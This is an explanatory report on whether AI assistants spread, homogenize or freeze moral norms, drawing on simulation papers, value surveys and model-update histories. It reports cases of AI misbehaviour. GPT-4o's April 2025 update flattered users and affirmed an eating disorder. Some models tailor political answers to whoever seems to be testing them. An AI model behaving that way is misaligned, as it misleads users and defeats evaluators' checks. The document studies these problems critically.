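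| If AI mainly... | New norms spread | Comparison groups | Dropping a mistaken norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| speeds up change | Faster | Remain if some communities decline the norm | May also be faster |
| makes views alike | At any speed | Disappear | Harder, because nobody can see an alternative |
| holds views in place | More slowly | Remain if views differed when AI arrived | Slower |

If AI holds moral views in place, premise 3 is weaker, because new norms would spread more slowly and people would have longer to notice harm. But premise 4 is stronger, because a society that already holds a mistaken norm would take longer to give it up. The worst case is that AI quickly spreads a mistaken norm to everyone and then holds it in place.

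AI can also add variety, as Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Machine Culture*. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, partly by playing a move that it calculated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it suddenly got better after the match. Players also began to invent moves that came from neither tradition nor AlphaGo. However, a Go player learns within hours whether a new move works, and nobody can test a new norm about marriage that quickly.

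### An assistant that remembers who you were

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study how personal assistants could hold values in place. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their model has three main quantities:

- *E*, the environment, is the set of values that would serve people best in current conditions. It changes over time.
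- *V* is the set of values a user actually holds.
- *M* is the assistant's record of the user's values, which it builds up from past behaviour.

Leaving out other people's influence, the values and the record change like this:

*rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)*

*rate of change of M = λ(V − M)*

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how fast the user learns from experience, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its record. Experience draws the user towards *E*, while the assistant draws the user back towards *M*, which is always somewhat out of date.

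If *E* moves at a steady speed, the user and the record end up moving at that speed too, but some distance behind. The record trails the user by the speed divided by *λ*. This pulls the user back, so the user falls further behind until the pull of experience is strong enough to balance it. The gap settles at

*E − V = (α + λ)/(λw) × speed of change*

With *λ* at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05, users lag the environment by 20 steps without AI influence, 40 steps when *α* is 0.1, and 120 steps when *α* is 0.5. If a step were a week, the most strongly influenced users would hold values more than two years out of date. But the model's steps have no fixed length, and nobody has measured *α* for a real assistant. Making the record update faster, by raising *λ* to 0.5, cuts the lag at *α* = 0.5 from 120 steps to 40.

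Users in the model rely on an assistant as long as its record matches their values. The size of any mismatch depends on the speed of change and on *λ*, but not on *α*, so people have no more reason to abandon an assistant that holds them far behind than one that barely affects them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and show that it gets worse if the assistant hides the mismatch by flattering users.

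"Lock-in" in the paper's basic model is a long delay rather than a permanent state. Although the paper describes strongly influenced users as trapped after a sudden change in conditions, its equations show that they catch up if conditions then stay still. They close half the gap in about 80 steps, compared with 14 steps for people without AI.

Two extensions of the model make the delay more serious. In one, the environment partly follows public opinion, as laws and institutions do. If it moves towards average opinion as fast as users learn, then without AI, society's values change half as fast as the outside pressures on them, and when *α* is 0.5, they change a seventh as fast as those pressures.

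In the other extension, the assistant also filters what users learn about the world. If half of what they learn reflects the assistant's record of their old views, the lag at *α* = 0.1 rises from 40 steps to 90. This extension matters most for moral mistakes, because people may hear about a norm's harm mainly through an assistant that tends to confirm what they already think.

### Where the uniformity comes from

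The model also has a result about uniformity. Imagine two equally large groups in unchanging conditions, one best suited to values at +1 and the other to values at −1. People are influenced by their contacts in both groups. The first group then ends up at

*w / (w + c + 2s)*

and the second at the same distance below zero. Here *s* is the strength of social influence, and *c* is a pull from the company that makes the assistants, which is zero in the basic model. Without social influence, each group reaches the values that suit it. If *s* equals *w*, the groups end at +⅓ and −⅓. If *s* is very large, both end at 0, which suits neither.

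Personal assistants do not cause this convergence. Once conditions stop changing, each assistant's record catches up with its user, and its pull disappears. The result therefore applies as much to railways and television as to AI. Contact doesn't always cause convergence, since separate clusters can survive if people ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own.

AI does make groups more alike in a version where the company gives all its assistants the same fixed values. The pull *c* then equals *αk/(λ + k)*, where *k* is the strength of the company's values in each assistant's record. If *α*, *λ* and *k* are all 0.1, two groups with no contact end at +0.5 and −0.5.

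That example puts the company's values halfway between the groups. If they are at +1 instead, under the same equations the first group stays at +1 and the second moves to 0. With *α* at 0.5, the second group ends at about +0.67, well onto the first group's side. So a company whose values already match one group's changes only the other group, and people in the first group may see no sign that the assistant influences anyone.

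Real chatbots combine the two designs. They adapt to each user, which tends to preserve differences in moral views, and they have defaults that their makers chose, which tend to reduce those differences.

### What if the new values are the mistake?

The model assumes that each group has a best set of values at each moment and that experience immediately draws people towards it. It therefore leaves out cases where people adopt a norm that seems good for twenty years and then turns out to harm their children.

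Under this assumption, any delay counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant anchored to people's earlier values might protect against these. If *E* were a fashion that people would later regret, a lag of 120 steps would give them time to find out. The model can therefore estimate how much AI delays moral change, but it can't show whether the delay is good.

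The same assumption weakens the remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose. Their adaptive assistant reduces its influence when a user's values are far from *E* and restores it once they are close. It also updates its record faster during the change, so that it doesn't later pull the user back to their old values. In simulations, this frees users from outdated values.

But to do this, the assistant needs a measure of how far the user is from the best values. If anyone had one, premise 1 would be false, and societies could find their moral mistakes without living through them. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need a substitute. Majority opinion would be easy to use, but it would be a bad choice. The assistant would stabilize the views of people who agreed with the majority and weaken dissenters' attachment to theirs, even though a community needs some people to keep unpopular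 options open.

Updating the record faster at all times would not require knowing *E*, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that adjusting quickly could make values swing back and forth.

### Do different companies' models share the same values?

Competition between AI companies would preserve some variety if their models had different moral defaults. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, 3,000 real requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, the models chose between actions that expressed different values, such as security or kindness. The researchers counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The results were almost identical across models, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Among 47 Americans who did a shorter version of the task, correlations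 between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

This contrast exaggerates how much more people differ from one another than models do. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so if someone's true rate of choosing a value was 10 percent, chance could easily move the measured rate by five or six points. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, so chance affected their rates much less. Two models with the same overall profile could also give opposite advice about the same dilemma.

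The models' average profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of the 47 people, so the models seem to rank values much as a typical American in the sample does, but without the differences between individuals. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), however, concludes that most leading models cluster around one extreme human profile. The two findings may be compatible, because Huang and colleagues found that the models ranked values in the usual human order but expressed their preferences more strongly.

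In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found much more disagreement. They wrote over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two good values, and compared the free-form answers of twelve models from four companies. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially. Anthropic's Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's models favoured efficiency.

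Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to expose disagreement, so their figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues averaged over thousands of choices, which hides disagreement about particular cases. Models could easily have the same general priorities and still respond differently to a hard request.

AI models' moral views may also be moving in the same direction. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models from six companies to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The companies' models differed, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. But at almost every company, the larger and more capable models' ratings were further from the American public's than the smaller models' were, with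 cruelty and unfairness judged more harshly and disloyalty and disobedience less harshly. The public's ratings came from a 2015 study, so some of the gap may reflect changes in American opinion since then.

The ranking also depends on how researchers ask. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten newer models from nine companies make thousands of choices between pairs of acts. Authority scored highest in eight models and loyalty in the other two, while sanctity scored lowest in all ten. But the scores were close. On the usual scale for such scores, the average gap between authority and sanctity means a model would favor authority about 57 percent of the time.

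Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, each with two options. All three were least likely to choose options that expressed care and connection, and favoured exploration and personal growth over these values. In Rahman and colleagues' study, conversations with AI moved participants in a similar direction, towards success and independence. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's, and they also used GPT-4o, one of the three models, to label the value each option expressed.

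Models also seem to give a narrower range of moral reasons than people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the values that people and models cited when explaining their judgements. The models relied more on a few common values, and the difference was greatest where the right answer was least clear. Someone who asks several chatbots a difficult question may therefore hear fewer considerations than if she asked several friends.

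This sameness may be partly fixable. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences varied far more than the answers of many leading models. When a model's answers are nearly all alike, asking people which they prefer reveals little about how people differ. The paper offers a way to collect preferences over more varied answers, and reports that standard training methods then learn people's different preferences better.

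### Writing alike and thinking alike

There is more research on whether AI makes writing alike than on whether it makes moral views alike. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The image of the river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers and the weaver in 13.6 percent, alongside many rarer images. Of the twelve topics they tried, time also produced some of the least varied answers. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users can partly counteract the sameness without waiting for companies to retrain their models.

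Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. People might compare time to a river too. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), did include people, and found that models' answers on standard creativity tests resembled one another substantially more than people's answers did.

AI use also makes people's own work somewhat more alike. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a review by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that individual work improves with AI, but variety across a population falls as more people use it.

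People can write in similar styles and still hold different opinions. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the style more uniform but did not change the core content. More worryingly, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that extensive AI use produced a 70 percent change in the stance of essays, from for or against to neutral. AI edits also shifted essays in the same direction whichever model made them.

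A person who submits a neutral essay may still hold a strong view. If people who object to a norm use AI to write about it and their objections come out neutral, readers will underestimate how many people object. AI could then weaken a sign that the norm may be mistaken, even if it doesn't change anyone's views.

Over time, writing with AI may also affect what people believe. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a loop in which models favour common ways of writing and reasoning, and their users absorb and reproduce those patterns. The evidence for this loop is strongest for style. Other researchers have proposed a similar loop as a route to lock-in. None of this research measured whether a population's moral views became more alike, and Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in the values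 their participants ranked highest.

### Can group boundaries protect variety?

Even if AI reduces variety, selection between groups might favour those that keep more of it. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) test this in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* with a model of how skills improve over generations. People in the model try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies them. Progress therefore depends on how much results vary as well as on their average.

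In the model, people use AI either as a substitute, letting it do most of the work, or as a complement, taking its suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. In one comparison, substitutes halve both the average copying error and the spread of results, while complements cut the error by 20 percent and the spread by only 5 percent.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented starting figures, suppose 1,000 people all copy the same expert, with an average error setting of 7 and a spread of 1 on the model's scale.

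| | Average person's distance below the expert | Next generation's best compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.4 | 0.5 better |
| AI as a complement | 5.1 | 1.5 better |
| AI as a substitute | 3.2 | 0.2 better |

People who use AI as a substitute do best at first, so others copy them, even though their group improves most slowly. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, the complement group overtook the substitute group after 18 generations. Substitute use took over before the complement group's advantage could spread if everyone could learn from everyone else, but complement use won when 85 percent of contacts were within a person's own group. With different settings, complement use won only when that share was above 90 percent.

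This result supports the idea that variety needs some protection from contact, but it applies only loosely to moral norms because everyone in the model agrees on what counts as skill. The model also assumes that AI narrows the spread of results, so it can't be evidence that AI does. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption lacks strong empirical support, and that AI might speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety.

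The model also leaves out a way AI could weaken the boundaries themselves. If every group consults the same chatbot, they all get its advice, even if they barely talk to one another. Zhong and colleagues recommend training many specialised models on different data instead of a few general ones. For example, a religious community could use an assistant trained on its own teachings, which would help preserve its norms, including any that harmed its members.

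Strong boundaries between groups can also block useful evidence. The American abolitionists who visited Antigua in 1837 learned from British emancipation only because they could travel there and report what they saw. In Zhong and colleagues' model, people who meet someone from another group may immediately copy how that person uses AI. To correct moral mistakes, groups need to see one another's results clearly but be slower to copy one another's norms.

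## What happens when a model update reaches everyone at once?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished by Friday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

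OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon complained. When one pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

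Even that was too slow to protect most users. If the update went from 5 to 95 percent of them in two days, then under the earlier model of how a norm spreads, someone would have had to notice the harm within about eight hours to keep the share at 12.5 percent. The model fits this case imperfectly, because an update spreads advice rather than beliefs.

A sycophantic model changes the moral advice people get, even if it doesn't promote a particular moral view. For example, a man who asks whether he was wrong to shout at his brother is more likely to hear that he was right.

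### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

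OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had doubts, but they could say little more than that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well.

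That small trial had a comparison group, since everyone else still had the old version. But it mostly measured whether people liked the model, and people can like flattery that is bad for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. People can misjudge a norm in the same way when its benefits appear before its harms, as seems to have happened with easier divorce.

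OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. But the problem persisted. In October 2026 the company was still updating GPT-6 to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's notices.

### How a moral default changes

A company can change a model's moral default by accident, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or on purpose. It can do so in several ways, some of which require no new training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its account of the GPT-4o episode include an example of each.

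| What the company changes | How this can affect moral advice | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns from different text or different sample answers | More recent data in the April 2025 update |
| Training scores | Training rewards different answers | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks |
| Published specification | Trainers aim for different behaviour | A section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, added in October 2025 |
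| System prompt | The same model gets new standing instructions | A more conversational personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 |
| The model itself | Users get a successor, sometimes in the middle of a conversation | Conversations begun with GPT-5.1 moved to newer models in March 2026 |

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where the provider changes how it delivers a model, from "product drift", where it replaces or removes the model behind a name. The provider alone decides on both kinds of change, and if it announces them, it does so in documents it can edit at any time.

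Some of the deliberate changes are public. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, in May 2024 and had revised it at least seven times by the end of October 2026. The 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) started from three goals: to release models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI's legal position and reputation. The October 2026 revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organized around five values instead: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

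The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found them similar in philosophy and in practice, but objected to OpenAI removing whole sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI had described its cuts as retiring style guidance, and he replied that loving humanity is not a style.

The revision kept a default of objectivity, which matters more for the spread of norms. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, said models should not steer users with an agenda. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version still tells models to approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it adds a default of following relevant social norms. If models follow those norms, they may do more to hold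 existing norms in place than to spread new ones.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its equivalent document, the constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the new text gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and plays a crucial part in training. *Claude’s Constitution* calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, though some specialized models do not fully fit it. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies' approaches have moved further apart, with OpenAI relying on rules and Anthropic on character and virtue.

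Public documents like these are better evidence of how a company is trying to change its model than of how the model has changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, uses the GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between a specification and a model's behavior. Developers in many countries now publish specifications, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance on writing them.

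### Do new versions give different moral answers?

An assistant's political behaviour sometimes changes between versions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July on the same political conversations. The two versions differed in which users they would answer and what they told them. Grok 4.3 still adapted its answers to conservative users but no longer did so for liberal users. The study can't show why the behaviour changed.

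A model can also change while keeping its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations twice, two months apart, using the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests.

Even a model version that is supposed to stay fixed may change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how much a model's moral verdicts depend on the way a question is put. In one such version, part of this bias halved in seven weeks, while a related part stayed the same to three decimal places. The study found no notice of any change. Ordinary randomness is an unlikely explanation, because in the same study, Claude models given identical questions two to four weeks apart gave matching answers 97.5 to 98.8 percent of the time.

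Other comparisons show little change between versions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored almost the same on a political test, between −1.10 and −1.18 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). *Auditing a Moving Target* cites a study that found an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 largely consistent on 18 biases in managers' decisions.

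Researchers can also mistake a stable default for a change. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) studied how utilitarian OpenAI's models were, meaning how readily they judged an act by its total effect on people's welfare. A replication, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), concludes that the models had a utilitarian default rather than a shift toward utilitarianism. On many wordings of a question, they uniformly recommended the utilitarian choice. The replication suggests that such a default may be more worrying than real moral reasoning, because it ignores the details of a case but reaches a huge number of people who may defer to it.

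Political tests are also harder to interpret because models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits* found that six models' shifts to the right for conservative askers were eight times as large as their shifts to the left. If a new version makes a different guess about who is testing it, its score may change even though its default answers have not.

Models' answers to moral and political questions change between some versions, occasionally without notice. None of these studies measured whether users' own views changed as a result.

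### Would anyone notice a subtler change?

People can easily recognize flattery, but not a small change in moral advice, because each person sees only a few answers. Suppose an update makes a model advise leaving a troubled marriage in 52 percent of cases instead of 50. If ten million people ask in a year, the model advises 200,000 more of them to leave, but none of them can tell that it has changed.

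A researcher would need about 9,800 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company could easily collect that many, but only if someone thinks to ask about marriage. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before April 2025 and still had no test for it when it launched that month's update.

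An outsider also needs access to the old version or a record of its answers. The Grok comparison was possible only because its author had kept conversations from February, and nobody can now ask Grok 3 new questions.

OpenAI's release notes describe two less famous mistakes, which suggest that how quickly a company corrects a mistake depends heavily on what it monitors. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In January 2026 it accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its "Extended" setting, and did not restore it for more than three weeks, until 4 February. Neither mistake concerned morals, but a quiet change in moral advice would probably be slow to correct, like the second mistake.

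Fixing a measured fault can also move the problem elsewhere. *Auditing a Moving Target* cites research on ride-sharing apps that had changed what drivers could see about a request. Drivers no longer discriminated when accepting requests, but they did when cancelling them afterwards. A model could likewise stop giving biased answers to direct questions but show the same bias when it edits a letter or suggests what to say to a colleague.

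Even a perfect measurement would not show whether the new advice is worse. OpenAI could call the April update a mistake because it violated the company's own Spec and the harm was obvious. But there is no agreed figure for how often a model should advise people to leave a marriage. If premise 1 is right, the company may have no reliable way to tell whether 50 or 52 percent is better before people have lived with the results. If users like the new advice, a trial that measures satisfaction will count the change as an improvement.

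### An adviser that learns from its users

Companies influence users through their models, but they also train those models on what users write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief that later evidence can hardly change.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. For a moral norm, this might be how much harm it does. The model works like this:

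1. At each step, everyone makes a new observation, which is right on average but has a random error.
2. Each user combines their own observations with the adviser's latest opinion. They discount the adviser's confidence by a factor *λ₂*, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means taking it at face value.
3. The adviser combines its own observations with all the users' latest opinions, discounting each user's confidence by *λ₁*.
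4. Users do not talk to one another.

The problem is double counting. Suppose a user, Maria, has seen one case where a norm did harm, and the adviser includes her observation in its next opinion. Maria then takes the adviser's opinion that the norm is harmful as independent confirmation, although it is partly based on her own observation. She becomes more confident without any new evidence. The adviser then includes her increased confidence in the opinion it gives everyone, and the process repeats.

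Whether this matters depends on how much confidence survives a round trip. If the adviser becomes one unit more confident, each user becomes *λ₂* units more confident. The adviser then takes back *λ₁* of that from each of the *N* − 1 users, so one unit returns as

*(N − 1)λ₁λ₂*

If the product is below 1, the echo fades and the group eventually learns the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows with every round trip while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the group becomes increasingly certain of a false value. Qiu and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with simulations. When the product was 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth, but when it was 1.1, all 15 runs settled on false values.

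A little trust is enough to pass the threshold. With 100 users, the product is 1 when *λ₁* and *λ₂* are both 0.1, and 4 when both are 0.2. In the second case, an observation from the first step counts about a million times (4¹⁰) as much as one made ten round trips later.

However, "false" in this result means only that the group's belief is not exactly right. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the equations imply that the final belief would typically be off by less than a tenth of the usual error in a single observation, because the early errors of so many people largely cancel out. A group that is certain of something slightly wrong may be no worse off than one that is still unsure.

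The result is more worrying if everyone's early observations are wrong in the same direction, a case the model excludes. A norm with early benefits and later harms would produce this error. The adviser and its users would agree that the norm was good while only the benefits were visible, and by the time the harms appeared, new observations would have almost no influence on their views.

The threshold also depends on how trust changes with the number of users. Qiu and colleagues recognize that people may trust each member of a large group less. If an adviser gave all its users together the weight of one fully trusted source, *(N − 1)λ₁* would equal 1, and beliefs would lock only if users trusted the adviser more than themselves. So a billion users do not make lock-in a billion times more likely. Fact-checking and AI knowledge from sources other than people also counteract lock-in, but the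 model omits both.

Qiu and colleagues then tried the loop with language instead of numbers. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an expert whose views came from the group. On all four topics, opinions ended up near one extreme. On one topic, opinions started in two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, most were around 0.9.

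The copies were told how much to trust the expert and shared the tendencies of a single model, so they may have agreed more easily than people would. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

### Did updates narrow what people talked about?

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models over about a year. They could not observe people's beliefs, so they measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote.

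They first used AI to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure covers the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely connected to morality, politics or religion. It ranges from 0, if the concepts in a set of messages are all the same, to 1, if they are all unrelated.

Over the year, this measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If AI were simply making everyone's concerns more alike, it should have fallen for both models. Some users may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

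A second test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden downward bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches with enough data. The results were less consistent on five other measures. At the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, four of the five showed no clear fall, and one of those four pointed upwards.

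Finally, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users, to check that the bends did not come from a change in who the users were. They adjusted for language, date and length of conversation, among other things. On all six measures, each user's messages appeared to become less varied after an update, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure fell just short.

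This is suggestive evidence that updates affected what people wrote about, but much weaker evidence of lock-in. If more people ask about an election one month, their messages become less varied even if nobody's opinion changes. A new version might also have been better at certain tasks, which would attract more of the same kind of question without any feedback loop. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest experiments that randomly change what a chatbot tells people, which AI companies could run most easily.

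### Does an update really reach everyone?

Even a very popular model has competitors, and they do not all change on the same day, so someone who disliked GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 could try Claude or Gemini. But competing models preserve less variety than you would expect from their number, because different companies' models seem to share many moral priorities.

Companies also keep some older versions available, but not for long. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90. Only paying users could still reach those models, and only by going into the settings. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and plans to remove it from ordinary chats on 23 December. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can often keep an old one for longer. But if a norm's harm takes twenty years to appear, people who use an older version for a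 few extra months are of little use as a comparison group.

By contrast, anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it unchanged. OpenAI released two downloadable models in August 2025. If a company discovered a harmful default in such a model, it could not withdraw the copies people already had.

Sometimes a company updates a model for only some of its users. The October 2026 change that made GPT-6 less flattering went to people with free accounts or the cheaper "Go" plan, while the main model on the more expensive plans stayed the same. Researchers could compare the two groups, but people who pay more for ChatGPT probably differ from other users in many ways.

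Users can also change the default. ChatGPT has settings for tone and warmth, and under the Model Spec a user can ask for a particular moral perspective, such as a Catholic one. These options mainly help people who already know what view they want, so the default matters most for those who have not thought about the question and never open the settings. Many users will ignore advice they don't like. Even the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment barely moved opinions.

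A model update therefore spreads a moral norm much more slowly and less uniformly than it spreads the model. A company can also withdraw an update much faster than a society can undo a law or custom. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, whereas the repeal of Prohibition took ten months after the vote in Congress. No custom could end in a day if millions of people had to change their habits, so premise 4 is weakest when a mistake is in one company's model and someone there has noticed it.

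The concern is stronger when the mistake takes years to notice. Restoring an old version does not repair the marriages or friendships that people ended on the new version's advice. After twenty years, there may be no suitable old version to restore. OpenAI trains new models partly on sample answers, some of them written by existing models. A moral default could therefore pass from one model to the next long after the company had retired the version that introduced it.

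## Can AI find moral mistakes sooner?

In 1970, combining the first two studies of babies' sleeping positions would have shown that sleeping on the front was dangerous. A language model could now do that calculation in minutes. Doing it in 1970 might have prevented many cot deaths, if parents had heard about the result and believed it.

AI may therefore speed up correction as well as change. If it shortened the detection delay as much as it raised the adoption rate, much of premise 4 would fail.

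### Searching records and conversations

Harms are easiest to find when someone has already written them down. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Anthropic's model Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the dashboards showed that clinics had seen over 6,000 women during pregnancy, but a health worker had attended only 1,762 of the births. The team is still investigating why. The gap is a good example of a possible error signal that was already in paper records, though this is a company's account of its own product.

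AI can also collect testimony. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to people in 159 countries and 70 languages after one week of invitations. The abolitionists Thome and Kimball took six months to study emancipation on three Caribbean islands. But they could talk to anyone they met and see conditions for themselves, whereas Anthropic heard only from Claude users who agreed to take part.

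Ordinary conversations with chatbots are a newer kind of record. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They used Claude to pick out the 308,210 that involved some judgement and name the values its answers expressed, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". They found 3,307 different values. Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 98.8 percent.

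A few of the values, such as "dominance" and "amorality," were alarming. They were very rare, with most appearing in about one conversation in 10,000, and may have appeared because users tricked Claude into breaking its rules. Someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one case that rare.

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, compared three versions of Claude across 309,815 conversations, after adjusting for what users asked about and the values they expressed. Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, while Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential. Anthropic suggests running the same analysis before and after each release to catch unexpected changes. This might have caught GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. It would be less likely to catch a change in advice about divorce,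 because the analysis reduces all of Claude's values to four scales, which capture only 15 percent of the variation. Advice on one subject could change a lot without moving the average on any scale.

These two studies measured what Claude expressed, not what happened to the people who read it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to looking for harm by searching 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Their regret is an error signal by the standard of rejection, and it appeared soon after the harm.

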